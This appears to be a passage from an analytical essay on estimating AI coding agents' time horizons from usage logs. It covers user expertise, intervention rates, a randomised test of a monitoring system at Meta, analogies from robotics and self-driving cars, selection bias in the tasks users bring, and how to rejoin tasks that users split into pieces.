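A novice's prompt typically led to about five agent actions, and an expert's to about 12. Most of this gap seems to come from differences in the work and the people. After Anthropic controlled for the type and estimated value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale added 9% to the number of actions. The four steps from novice to expert would therefore add about 41%, compared with 140% before the controls.

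Even that 41% may not be an effect of expertise. Claude's ratings were partly based on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. These are all aspects of supervision, so the study partly compares one aspect with another. The number of actions per prompt also depended on who made the decisions, averaging about eight when users made over 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do.

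Expertise also affects how sessions end, which matters more for estimating a horizon. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had succeeded and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher had it in 28 to 33%. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91 to 92% for the more expert users. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its subject and value, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

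If all these sessions involved tasks of the same length and the hazard was constant, the agent's horizon would appear 1.6 times as long for users rated intermediate or higher as for novices when measured by verified success, and 2.9 times as long when measured by partial success. Part of the difference in verified success could arise because experts ask for tests more often and so leave more evidence. But novices also gave up more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

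### Why interventions fell at Anthropic

From August to December 2025, interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that its staff were giving Claude more autonomy and getting better results with less intervention.

If every intervention marked a failure and sessions contained the same amount of work throughout, these figures would imply that the horizon grew by 64%. However, several other changes could have reduced the number of interventions:

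- Staff may have learned to write clearer requests, so the agent needed fewer corrections.
- More of them may have used auto-approve, which would matter if approvals counted as interventions.
- Their sessions may have contained fewer runs.
- Running several agents at once would leave less time to watch each one.
- The product may have improved around the model, for example by finding relevant files more reliably.
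- Different people may have been using it, or using it for different things. In August, the team that trains Claude used Claude Code mostly to build features, while the security team used it mostly to understand existing code, according to Anthropic's earlier study of its staff.

A shift to easier tasks is a less likely explanation. Between February and August 2025, staff gave Claude Code harder tasks, and the share of transcripts devoted to design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. If tasks kept getting harder, interventions should have increased. Anthropic also released stronger models that autumn, so better agents probably explain part of the change, but we can't tell how much.

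The doubling in success is less independent evidence than it seems. Anthropic had Claude sort sessions into four levels of complexity and judge whether each session had succeeded. If Claude relied on users' complaints to judge this, it would find fewer failures when users complained less, even if the work was no better. The intervention figure is also an average over all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest level. Counting interventions on the hardest tasks and having people check a sample of the results would be more informative.

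### Grouping users and following them over time

The simplest correction is to divide runs by permission setting and experience, and compare only within each group. This also deals with changes in the mix of users, which can hide a rise in every group. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Share of gaps in October | Mean gap in October | Share of gaps in January | Mean gap in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
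| New users | 50% | 4 minutes | 80% | 5 minutes |
| Experienced users | 50% | 12 minutes | 20% | 15 minutes |
| Everyone | 100% | 8 minutes | 100% | 7 minutes |

The mean gap grew by 25% in both groups but fell overall, because new users have shorter gaps and made up more of the total in January. An analyst can correct this by applying October's shares to January's gaps, which gives a mean of 10 minutes and recovers the 25% rise. Conversely, if no new users join and existing ones gain experience, the overall mean rises even if neither group's mean changes.

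The median run length Anthropic reported stayed flat while Claude Code was gaining users quickly, so run length could have risen within every experience group or not changed in any of them. Only a breakdown by experience would show which happened.

Grouping can't remove unmeasured differences between users, such as patience. It can also remove part of the effect we want to measure. Suppose a new model is so reliable that cautious users turn on auto-approve for the first time. They join the auto-approve group but still check more often than its existing members, so the group's average gap may fall because the model improved. It is therefore better to group users by the setting they had before the new model came out.

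Comparing the same user before and after a model change is stronger, because it also removes the effect of any habit that stays constant. A developer who checks every 10 minutes will probably do so with both models, so a change in failures per hour is more likely to come from the model. But people gain experience and change projects in the meantime. If each user's interruption rate really rises from 5% to 9% with experience, an unchanged agent would appear to get worse.

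Data from people who keep using the old model can help correct for this. Suppose the mean gap rises from 10 to 15 minutes among people who switch, and from 10 to 12 among people who don't. The 20% rise in the second group suggests that gaps were growing anyway. Dividing 15 by 12 gives an increase of 25% for the new model, instead of 50%. This assumes that gaps in both groups would have grown by the same percentage without the new model, which is doubtful if the people who switch first are the most enthusiastic or have the hardest problems.

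### What a randomised test can show

The strongest correction is to randomly assign agents to users or sessions. Users' habits, experience and tasks should then be similar on average across agents, even in ways nobody measured.

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind at Meta. Wink is a system that checks a coding agent's work every few steps for repetitive loops, failed tool calls and departures from the user's instructions. It found these problems in about 29% of nearly 43,000 earlier recordings of agents at work. When it finds a problem, it sends the agent a correction that the user can't see.

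For 15 days, Meta split its live traffic evenly between agents with and without Wink:

| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% | 0.0096 |
| Agent run time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if Wink had no effect, so the fall in run time could more easily be due to chance. The fall in interventions is about a ninth as large as the one among Anthropic's staff, but its cause is clearer because users in both halves had the same 15 days to gain experience, and any new project or product update should have affected both halves about equally.

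The test also shows that results can be misleading without a comparison group. In the 5,194 sessions where Wink made a single correction, a language model classified 91% of agents as having recovered. Interventions fell by only 4.2% across all sessions, so the recovery rate alone could exaggerate how much of engineers' time Wink saved. Some agents would have recovered anyway, which Nanda and colleagues saw happen when a correction arrived late. Engineers may have ignored many of the problems Wink caught. Some corrections also led the agent to stop and ask the user a question, which would offset part of the benefit.

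Even in a clean experiment, the wrong measure can hide an effect. Run time and interventions per session fell by almost the same percentage, so the average run time per intervention hardly changed. An analyst using that measure would conclude that Wink did nothing for autonomy. Interventions per hour of human task time would avoid this problem, because random assignment should give both halves similar work. If we treat every intervention as a failure and assume a constant hazard, a 4.2% fall in this rate would lengthen the horizon by about 4.4%.

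The test measures a relative change, not the horizon itself. Engineers supervised the agents in both halves, so we don't know how the agents in either half would have done alone. The result may also not hold outside Meta, and fewer interventions don't prove that the finished code was better.

The result also depends on whether the experimenter randomizes agents by session or by user. If each session gets a random agent and users can't tell which, they have little chance to adapt their habits to it, so the result mostly reflects the agent. If each user is randomly assigned one agent for months, the result also includes the effect of any trust they gain or lose in it. The first design is better for estimating a horizon, and the second for predicting how much people will intervene after a release.

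An experimenter can also keep the agent the same and randomise the supervision. For example, half of the runs could require approval for every command, while the other half let the agent work until it stops. If close supervision halves the agent's failures per hour of human task time, a horizon estimated from closely supervised runs is about twice as long as the horizon for an agent working without approvals. Someone would have to grade the finished work in both halves, because users who watch less closely notice fewer errors.

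### Neglect time in robotics

Long before coding agents existed, robotics researchers tried to measure autonomy by the time between interventions. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, the time it can work without human attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level.

Neglect time also helps predict how many robots one person can operate, a number called *fan-out*. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculate it from how long a robot stays active and how long the operator spends interacting with it. If a robot needs 2 minutes of instruction and then works alone for 18, it takes up 10% of the operator's time, so one person could in theory operate ten.

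Neglect time ends when the robot's performance drops, whereas a gap between interventions in a coding agent's log, which can look similar, ends when the user decides to step in. A nervous user may return after 10 minutes to an agent that could have worked for another hour. Another user may come back from lunch to an agent that got stuck 50 minutes earlier.

*Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, by Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, avoids this problem by measuring neglect in an experiment. A second task takes operators' attention away from the robot, and the experimenters observe how well the robot performs in the meantime. A similar experiment with coding agents would keep users busy for a set time and then grade the agent's work. Ordinary logs can't provide the same measurement, because users tend to leave the agent alone when they expect it to do well.

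Later work shows that neglect also depends on the person and the task. Someone who trusts a robot less is likely to keep paying attention to it even after sending it off to work independently (*Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR*, 2023). In *Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions*, Acosta Calderon, Mohan and colleagues (2010) added false alarms to the model and found that task complexity affects both false alarms and the robot's performance. In coding, a false alarm might be a question that the agent could have answered by reading one more file. Such a question ends the gap without showing any limit to what the agent can do.

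Users don't always want a long neglect time. *Workflow Complexity for Collaborative Interactions* (2017) notes that medical professionals may want a less independent agent. Programmers may want the same of an agent with access to a payment system, so short gaps between interventions on such work can reflect the stakes more than the agent's ability.

### Disengagements in self-driving cars

Tests of self-driving cars are a closer parallel to usage logs, because the data comes from real roads. A *disengagement* occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode because the system has a problem or the human test driver takes over. California long required companies to report every disengagement and the miles they drove. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles reports that test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026).

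Miles per disengagement became a common way to compare self-driving car companies and track progress. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the best rate as 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 and 76 in 2019, which is about 5,100 and 13,200 miles per disengagement. But it warns that the disengagement rate may fall as drivers come to trust a car more, even if the system hasn't changed. The same problem arises when a developer learns to check a coding agent every 60 minutes instead of every 10.

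Comparisons between companies have similar problems. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) reports about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles for Waymo and Cruise, 0.2 for Pony AI and 0.6 for Zoox. The sixfold difference could reflect better technology, easier roads or more relaxed drivers. *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) notes that companies may also differ in what they count as a disengagement.

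Disengagement figures are more useful when they are split by whether the car or the driver started the disengagement. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes earlier research in which automatic disengagements became less common as the cars gained experience, while the rate of manual ones stayed high. The review interprets this as a sign that people still didn't trust the technology. It could also mean that drivers were catching problems the cars didn't recognise. For coding agents, the equivalent is to report the agent's questions separately from users' interruptions, though this still doesn't show whether a user was right to step in.

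California has since stopped requiring disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report a test driver's takeover only when a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking and immobilised vehicles, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

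Analysts of coding agents could likewise count only interventions that follow a real failure, which would remove most of the difference between cautious and relaxed users. But someone has to decide what counts as a failure, and a company judging its own product has a reason to be lenient. The narrower count also leaves out failures that a person prevented by stepping in, which makes the horizon estimate too long.

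## Estimating a horizon from success rates on tasks users chose

An analyst can also estimate a time horizon from real use without using run length. For each transcript, the analyst judges how long the task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. The horizon is the task length at which half the tasks succeed. This is closer to METR's method, and the result doesn't depend on how fast the model runs or how long a user takes to approve a command. The main weakness is that users choose the tasks, and they tend to choose ones they expect the agent to complete.

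### Anthropic's two estimates

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) estimated horizons this way in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, from one week of Claude use in November 2025. They sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and one million transcripts from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude matched each transcript to an entry in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks. It also estimated how long the work would take a competent professional without AI, and judged whether the task had succeeded.

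Appel and colleagues averaged the times and success rates within each O\*NET task, then fitted a straight line to the averages for each product:

| | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Average human task time | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Average success rate | 49% | 67% |
| Task length at which the line reaches 50% | 3.5 hours | About 19 hours |

The success rate in API use fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the sample. In a summary of the report, Anthropic (2026) suggests that horizons estimated from usage are longer because users choose tasks they are more confident will work and can break complex tasks into smaller steps.

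The API estimate is within a factor of two of METR's, which is close given how imprecise METR's own horizon estimates are. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the fitting method, the definition of success and users' choice of tasks can each change the estimate by at least a factor of two.

### How the fit affects the horizon

The 19 hours is an extrapolation, since the average Claude.ai task would take a person only about three hours. Appel and colleagues assumed that success falls by the same number of percentage points for every extra hour. METR's logistic curve instead lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount for every doubling of task length. The two assumptions can fit the same short tasks and still disagree about long ones, as these invented success rates show:

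| Success rates | Horizon from a straight line | Horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 60% at half an hour, 45% at six hours | 4.2 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 69% at one hour, 64% at six hours | 20 hours | About 590 hours |

The first row resembles the API data, where success crosses 50% among the tasks users brought, so the choice of curve matters less. The second resembles Claude.ai, where the 19-hour horizon results mostly from fitting a straight line. It is safer to conclude that success on Claude.ai stayed above 50% for most of the tasks people brought.

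Averaging within O\*NET tasks largely cancels out random errors in Claude's time estimates, because each point in the plot covers at least 100 conversations. But one O\*NET task can include very different jobs. Appel and colleagues note that a debugging task could mean fixing a small error in one function or restructuring a whole codebase. Suppose 90% of debugging requests take half an hour and succeed 80% of the time, while the other 10% take 20 hours and always fail. The plot would show a 72% success rate at about two and a half hours, even though none of the requests were that length.

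Averaging also changes how much each kind of work counts. A line fitted by ordinary least squares passes through the average of its data. If it were fitted to individual API transcripts, it would pass through a 49% success rate at 1.7 hours and so cross 50% at a shorter time, under half the published figure. The published line is higher, probably because it gives every O\*NET task equal weight. With equal weights, correcting software errors, which made up a tenth of the API sample (about 100,000 transcripts), would count no more than a task with 100 transcripts.

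The estimates also cover much more than coding. Requests to develop, debug or optimise software on Claude.ai would take a person 3.3 hours on average, close to the overall average, but succeeded only 61% of the time. A horizon for software alone would probably be shorter than 19 hours.

### What counts as a task and as a success

API requests carry no information linking them to earlier ones, so each API transcript is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. For a coding agent, this is one step of a run. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Learning curves*, the next Index report, that Claude Code had become a large share of the sampled API traffic by February 2026, and that its work appears there as many small calls, each labelled as a distinct task.

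Suppose an agent reads a file halfway through an eight-hour job. The judge could count that call as a success on a five-minute task, which would hide how the long job ended. Or it could count the call as a failure on an eight-hour task because the job isn't finished, which would make the agent look worse than it is. An analyst with complete session logs can avoid both problems by judging whole runs.

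Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether tasks succeeded, and it had also done most of the work in the sample. Appel and colleagues compared candidate judges with a human researcher on a small set of Claude.ai conversations whose users had given feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. The judge's ratings matched the human ratings better when it was asked a simple question about success than when it was asked a detailed one. Appel and colleagues describe the measures as "directionally accurate", meaning good enough to show which tasks go better than others.

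Estimating a horizon requires more than that, because the result depends on exactly where success crosses 50%. The API line falls by roughly 3 percentage points per hour, and the Claude.ai line by about 1 if it passes near the averages in the table. If the judge overstated success rates by 5 percentage points, the API horizon would drop from 3.5 hours to about 2, and the Claude.ai horizon from 19 hours to about 14.

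The judge also has no record of what happened after the conversation, when a program that looked finished may fail or the user may throw it away. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and at least partial success 89% of the time. The 50% point therefore falls below the typical session if success must be verified, and far beyond it if partial success is enough.

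Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, provide a way to calculate how much the definition matters. They had 41 language models attempt text-based work drawn from more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks, and workers with relevant experience graded the results from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that the work was just good enough to use without edits, and an 8 that it matched an average worker's. With $t$ as the human task time in minutes, the fitted curves were

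$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=1.02-0.27\log_{10}t\quad\text{(7 or higher)}$$

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=0.57-0.26\log_{10}t\quad\text{(8 or higher)}$$

Setting the left side to zero gives a horizon of about 6,000 minutes (100 hours) for work that is just good enough and 156 minutes (2.6 hours) for average work. The average success rates for these two standards, 60% and 49.7%, differ by only about 10 percentage points, but the horizons differ almost fortyfold because success hardly depends on task length. For a score of 9, which means better than an average worker, the curve is below 50% at every realistic length.

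Flat curves also exaggerate progress, because a small gain in success can produce a large gain in horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found such a flat stretch in METR's data. Mertens and colleagues found that the task length at which the best models reached a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while the failure rate took more than two years to halve, and they prefer to report the change in success rates. An analyst of usage logs should therefore publish the success rates at several task lengths alongside any horizon.

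### How users' choices change the success rate

Nguyen and Fithian's definition of a horizon shows where users' choices come in. If $\mathcal D$ is the distribution from which the tasks are drawn, $T$ is a task's human time and $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

$$p(t)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[Y\mid T=t],\qquad h=p^{-1}(0.5)$$

The success rate at five hours is an average over the five-hour tasks in $\mathcal D$. Changing which five-hour tasks are in $\mathcal D$ changes the horizon $h$, even if the agent stays the same.

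Suppose half of all five-hour tasks are easy for the agent, which completes 80% of them, and half are hard, with a success rate of 20%. The agent's success rate on all five-hour tasks is 50%, so its horizon is five hours. Users have learned roughly what it can do, and 90% of the five-hour tasks they bring are easy. The logs then show a success rate of

$$0.9\times 80\%+0.1\times 20\%=74\%$$

If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, a 74% success rate on five-hour tasks implies a horizon of about 17 hours. The estimate from the logs would be more than three times the true horizon, even if the judge had made no mistakes about time or success.

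This error arises when the tasks users bring are easier or harder than other tasks of the same length. If users bring mostly short tasks, there are fewer long tasks to learn from, but this doesn't cause the error because the method compares tasks of the same length.

Users could also bring harder tasks than average, for example by doing familiar work themselves and asking the agent for help when they are stuck. Appel and colleagues mention that the choice may also depend on the effort of explaining a task to Claude and the time a success would save. If explaining a task and checking the result take half an hour in total, a one-hour task is worth bringing only if the agent has more than a 50% chance of success, while a five-hour task needs only more than 10%. Users would then be choosier about short tasks, which would make success appear to fall faster with length than it really does. Long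 tasks usually take more time to explain and check, though, which would reduce this effect.

METR (2026) has direct evidence that developers choose tasks by how much they expect AI to help. In an experiment with 57 open-source developers, participants submitted tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take AI two hours but take 20 hours by hand. Tasks like these were missing from the experiment but would be common in usage logs. Some developers also said they attempted different kinds of tasks with agents, ones that suited AI's strengths. METR didn't measure how much these choices raised the agents' success rate, so the size of the error in Anthropic's horizons is unknown.

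Success may fall slowly with task length in Anthropic's data for reasons other than users' choice of tasks. Researchers chose the tasks in Mertens and colleagues' study, and the slope there was still only about a quarter as steep as in Kwa and colleagues' data. The slope was almost as shallow for computer and mathematical tasks as for the whole sample. Random errors in the task times could explain the difference only if they were typically 5.5-fold, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible. They suggest that the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks mostly have definite answers and theirs are often open-ended. Their sample was also selected, though, because GPT-4 first removed tasks on which it estimated that AI would save less than 10% of the time.

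### Why a better model may show no gain

Users adjust to what a model can do. In the example above, suppose a new model completes 95% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones. Users notice, and now bring mostly hard tasks:

| Model | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all five-hour tasks | Easy share of tasks brought | Success in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 74% |
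| New | 95% | 60% | 78% | 40% | 74% |

Appel and colleagues warn that users may respond to a new model with harder versions of the same O\*NET task. The logs could then show no progress even if the new model is much better.

Claude Code's users seem to be bringing bigger jobs. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Success rates rose over the same period, so harder tasks didn't entirely cancel out the improvement. The prices are coarse estimates, and a more expensive task isn't always harder for an agent.

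Comparing two models in the same week has a similar problem. *Learning curves* reports that people with paid Claude.ai accounts used Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of models at the time, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. API customers were even more likely to switch to Opus for higher-paid work. If users save their hardest problems for Opus, its success rate in the logs will understate its advantage over cheaper models.

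The mix of users can also change a horizon. People who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and about 3 points more often on the same kind of task. Success on Claude.ai changes so little with task length that a 5-point difference shifts the horizon by about five hours. The sample excluded people who had stopped using Claude, and some may have left because it failed at their work, which would raise the estimate. New users can lower the estimate if they bring shorter tasks. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average human task time on Claude.ai fell by about two minutes as more casual users joined, even though Anthropic released two stronger Opus models in that period.

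Anthropic said in January 2026 that it would track the horizon in further reports, but the main texts of *Learning curves* and the June report don't repeat the estimate. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) explains that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because sessions increasingly consist of long agentic tasks. In mid-November, the Index's home page still gave 26 June as the date of its last update. There is therefore no published trend to compare with METR's, and the January figures describe one week of use, mostly of a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

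### Data on the tasks users didn't bring

An analyst who knows the mix of tasks in the full set can correct part of the error. In the example with the old model, the logs contain both easy and hard tasks, with success rates of 80% and 20%. Weighting the two groups equally, as in the full set, recovers the true 50%. Someone has to sort the tasks by difficulty without knowing how they turned out, because otherwise every failure will look like a hard task.

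This correction works poorly when users bring few hard tasks. Among 100 five-hour tasks in the logs, only 10 would be hard, and 2 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate on hard tasks from about 3% to 56%. The corrected estimate for all five-hour tasks could then be between 41% and 68%. If users brought no hard tasks, the true rate for all five-hour tasks could be anywhere between 40% and 90%.

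A better source is a list of work that exists before anyone decides whether to use an agent, such as a project's open issues. Analysts could estimate the human time for every issue, record which ones developers gave to the agent, and ask why they kept the others. They could then give the agent a random sample of the issues developers kept. METR's experiment shows why the list shouldn't depend on what developers choose to submit. To reduce this problem, METR is considering using fixed tasks, as well as running shorter experiments with higher pay so that more people follow the rules.

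Surveys are cheaper but less reliable. For the June report, Anthropic asked users what share of their work tasks AI could do on its own, and linked about 9,700 people's answers to their Claude use. The share they reported was higher than the share of tasks that, by Anthropic's measure, people in their occupations already do with Claude. Claude may therefore be able to do some of the tasks that users don't bring to it, and if so, treating every unattempted task as a failure would be too pessimistic. But the answers are opinions from fairly regular users, and many people do only some of the tasks listed for their occupation. A survey would be more useful for estimating a horizon if it asked about specific recent tasks, including how long each took and why the person didn't give it to an agent.

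## Rejoining tasks that users broke up

Users often break complex tasks into smaller steps, which may be one reason Anthropic's usage-based horizons of 3.5 and 19 hours were longer than METR's. An agent that completes eight one-hour steps while someone checks each one hasn't shown that it could do the eight-hour job alone. To use these steps as evidence, an analyst has to work out which belong to the same job.

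### Where a task begins and ends

We can identify sessions from logs and divide them into runs with counting rules, but neither step shows where a task ends. TraceLab's sessions average 9.2 runs, with a median of one and a 99th percentile of 137. A single run could be a complete task or a small part of one, and 137 runs probably cover several tasks.

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt whole tasks from SWE-chat and from a company's internal logs. About 14% of these tasks spanned more than one session, and 87.6% depended on something the user said after the opening message. A session can also include more than one task. SWE-chat's recording tool lists the open sessions each time it saves a checkpoint, usually when the developer commits code. About half the sessions appear at more than one checkpoint, and about a third of checkpoints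 list more than one session.

How much work counts as one task is partly a matter of choice. In *Codified Context*, Vasilopoulos (2026) describes building a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation with Claude Code over 70 days, with 283 sessions, 2,801 prompts and 148 commits. We could count this as one task or as 2,801. A reasonable middle course is to define a task as the smallest piece of work worth delivering by itself, such as a working save system.

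### How splitting changes the estimate

Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and a constant hazard. It completes a one-hour task 71% of the time and an eight-hour job 6% of the time. If a user instead divides the eight-hour job into eight one-hour pieces, checks each result and has the agent repeat any piece that failed, the user always ends up with a finished job. This takes an average of 8/0.71, or about 11 runs, of which about three fail.

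Checking each piece of a split job helps because it stops a failure in one piece from ruining the rest. Splitting alone doesn't improve the agent's chances. The probability that all eight pieces succeed at the first attempt is $0.71^8$, or about 6%, the same as for the whole job.

The same log then supports very different horizons:

| What the analyst scores | Result | Apparent horizon |
|---|---|---|
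| The finished job | Success at 8 hours | 8 hours or more |
| Each piece as a separate task | 71% success at 1 hour | 2 hours |
| The longest run | 1 hour of human work | 1 hour |

Scoring the pieces gives the right answer here only because the hazard is constant, the user notices every failure, and the pieces are as hard per hour as the whole job. With a Weibull curve and $k=0.6$, a 71% success rate at one hour would imply a horizon of 3.2 hours. Real pieces may also be easier than the whole, because the user has already worked out how they fit together. We can't learn from one-hour pieces how well an agent keeps an eight-hour job coherent.

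### A procedure for rejoining runs

An analyst with full transcripts can rebuild tasks as follows:

1. Link runs that share a project and branch, lead to the same commits and pursue the same stated goal.
2. Mark any run that attempts the same work again as a retry.
3. Record who divided up the work and who checked it.
4. Estimate the human time for the whole task once. Adding up the runs in the example would give 11 hours for an eight-hour job, because it counts the retries. METR also warns that users of agents break work into small steps that a person would skip.
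5. Score the whole task as assisted if a person planned, checked or corrected any of it, and store the number of retries and corrections.

An assisted task is not an unaided success at its full length, but it is still some evidence of whether the agent could have done it alone. In the example, 6% of jobs need no retries, which matches the unaided success rate. An analyst could therefore count a rejoined task as a probable unaided success only if every piece worked the first time. In real logs, this count may be too high because the user's plan helped, or too low because the agent might have found some of its own mistakes later.

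Lu and colleagues have published the most detailed method for linking sessions. They first connect neighbouring commits on a branch if the commits are at most 24 hours apart and share at least one session. A language model then reads each session alongside the code changes. A link is kept only if, in all three votes, the model identifies specific events in the conversation that led to those changes. Of 2,572 links, the model confirmed 1,926, and its votes were split on 68. It rejected the other 578, more than a fifth of the total, because it judged that the session hadn't helped produce the code.

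The model next divides the linked commits by goal. Lu and colleagues run this step twice and keep a task only if both runs give the same first and last commit. The two runs agreed on 356 tasks, while another 159 appeared in only one of them, so a single run is likely to produce many boundaries that a second wouldn't reproduce.

Four engineers who had written the company's code then reviewed 28 of its rebuilt tasks, with two engineers reviewing each task. They accepted the task boundaries in 94.6% of reviews. That is encouraging, but the tasks had already passed all the filters and came from a single codebase.

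Pull requests make linking easier because they already group the work on one change. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) covers an agent that developers direct by commenting on a pull request. It counts all the comments the agent answers in one session as one human intervention. It includes only comments that mention the agent by name, which leaves out discussion between people.

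### How links fail

Some rules join work that doesn't belong together. One such rule links runs that touch the same file. In *AtomicCommitBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can sort a large code change into separate commits, 35.4% of cases had a file with edits from more than one commit. In Vasilopoulos's project, a document describing the save system came up in 74 sessions, and at least five later features relied on it. Linking sessions by that document would combine several features into one large task.

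Other rules split work that belongs together. Under the 24-hour limit, a job that a developer leaves on Friday and resumes on Monday becomes two tasks. Switching products partway through a job also splits it if the analyst has logs from only one product. Of the 43 developers in TraceLab, 16 used both Claude Code and Codex. Zhu and colleagues replaced the names of users and projects with consistent pseudonyms, so outsiders can link sessions by person and project. But they can't compare the sessions' goals without the text.

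Retries in a new session are especially harmful because they can hide failures completely. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 60. For the other 40, the users close the session without comment, open a new one, explain the task better and get what they wanted. A judge that reads each session alone and treats silence as approval would count 140 successes in 140 attempts. Once each retry is joined to its original session, the count is 60 successes and 40 failures on first attempts.

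METR's judge had this weakness even though its instructions included an example where a user left after a failed attempt and the correct score was failure. The example only helps if the judge has evidence that the attempt failed. The state of the code at the start of the second session can provide that evidence. If the second session starts from the same commit as the first and the user makes the same request, they have probably thrown the first attempt away.

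A retry often comes with more human help than the first attempt. When a long debugging session made no progress, Vasilopoulos found it faster to write a specialised agent with knowledge of that part of the project and restart the task. Success on the second attempt is then weak evidence of what the agent could have done with the original request.

Failed tasks are also more likely to be missing from the data. Lu and colleagues want tasks they can turn into tests, so they keep only work that ended in committed code with 100 to 5,000 changed lines. A horizon estimated from those tasks would be far too long. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if the abandoned sessions missing from SWE-chat made up a fifth of the total and scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100. They could unambiguously match only 47.7% of the sessions they do have to lines of committed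 code.

### Credit for planning and checking

A person who splits a job well has already done part of the work. Anthropic had a model list the important decisions in each Claude Code session and attribute each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Applying the same method to rejoined tasks would show which jobs the agent planned and which it did by following someone else's plan.

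Suppose that in the eight-hour example, designing the pieces takes a person an hour and checking them takes 30 minutes. If the user does both, the agent has done at most 6.5 hours of the work. Subtracting this time isn't enough, though, because a good plan can make the remaining work much easier.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes two runs on the same codebase in which a manager agent, with no human planner, assigned files to several engineer agents. The runs had pass rates of 8.7% and 34.3%. In the better run, the manager assigned an engineer to a file that many tests depended on, which it never did in the worse run. This is only one pair of runs, but a user who points an agent to the right file may be helping in the same way.

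### Why the user split the task

In *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use an agent in the code editor Cursor on 33 open issues. Developers who gave the agent one part at a time resolved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue. They also used more prompts, averaging 11.0 per issue instead of 7.0.

The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these success rates are long out of date. The developers also chose whether to split their issues, and those who did gave the agent more of their own knowledge. Even the 38% isn't an unaided success rate, because developers could give the agent plenty of help over seven prompts.

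One participant trusted the agent with self-contained issues but guided it through those that involved several parts of the code. That kind of splitting reflects what the agent can do. Users also split tasks for reasons that have nothing to do with its limits:

| Reason for splitting | Sign in the log | Evidence about the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would fail | It tried the whole task first and failed | A failure at full length |
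| Habit | The user splits tasks the same way whatever the model | None |
| Review | Each piece ends in its own pull request | None |
| Parallel work | The runs overlap in time | None |
| The user hadn't decided what to build | Later runs add or change requirements | None, because no complete request existed at the start |

Splitting work for review is common enough that *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a survey, asks who should divide work into chunks that a person can review. The last reason in the table may be common too. Lu and colleagues looked at 40 later sessions from tasks that spanned several sessions, and in 33 of those sessions the user added to or changed the request.

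These signs aren't conclusive. A developer who learned last year that the agent fails at large jobs may split every job in advance, which looks like habit. The developer may also keep splitting jobs after the agent can handle them whole, so their logs would show no progress even after a much better model came out.

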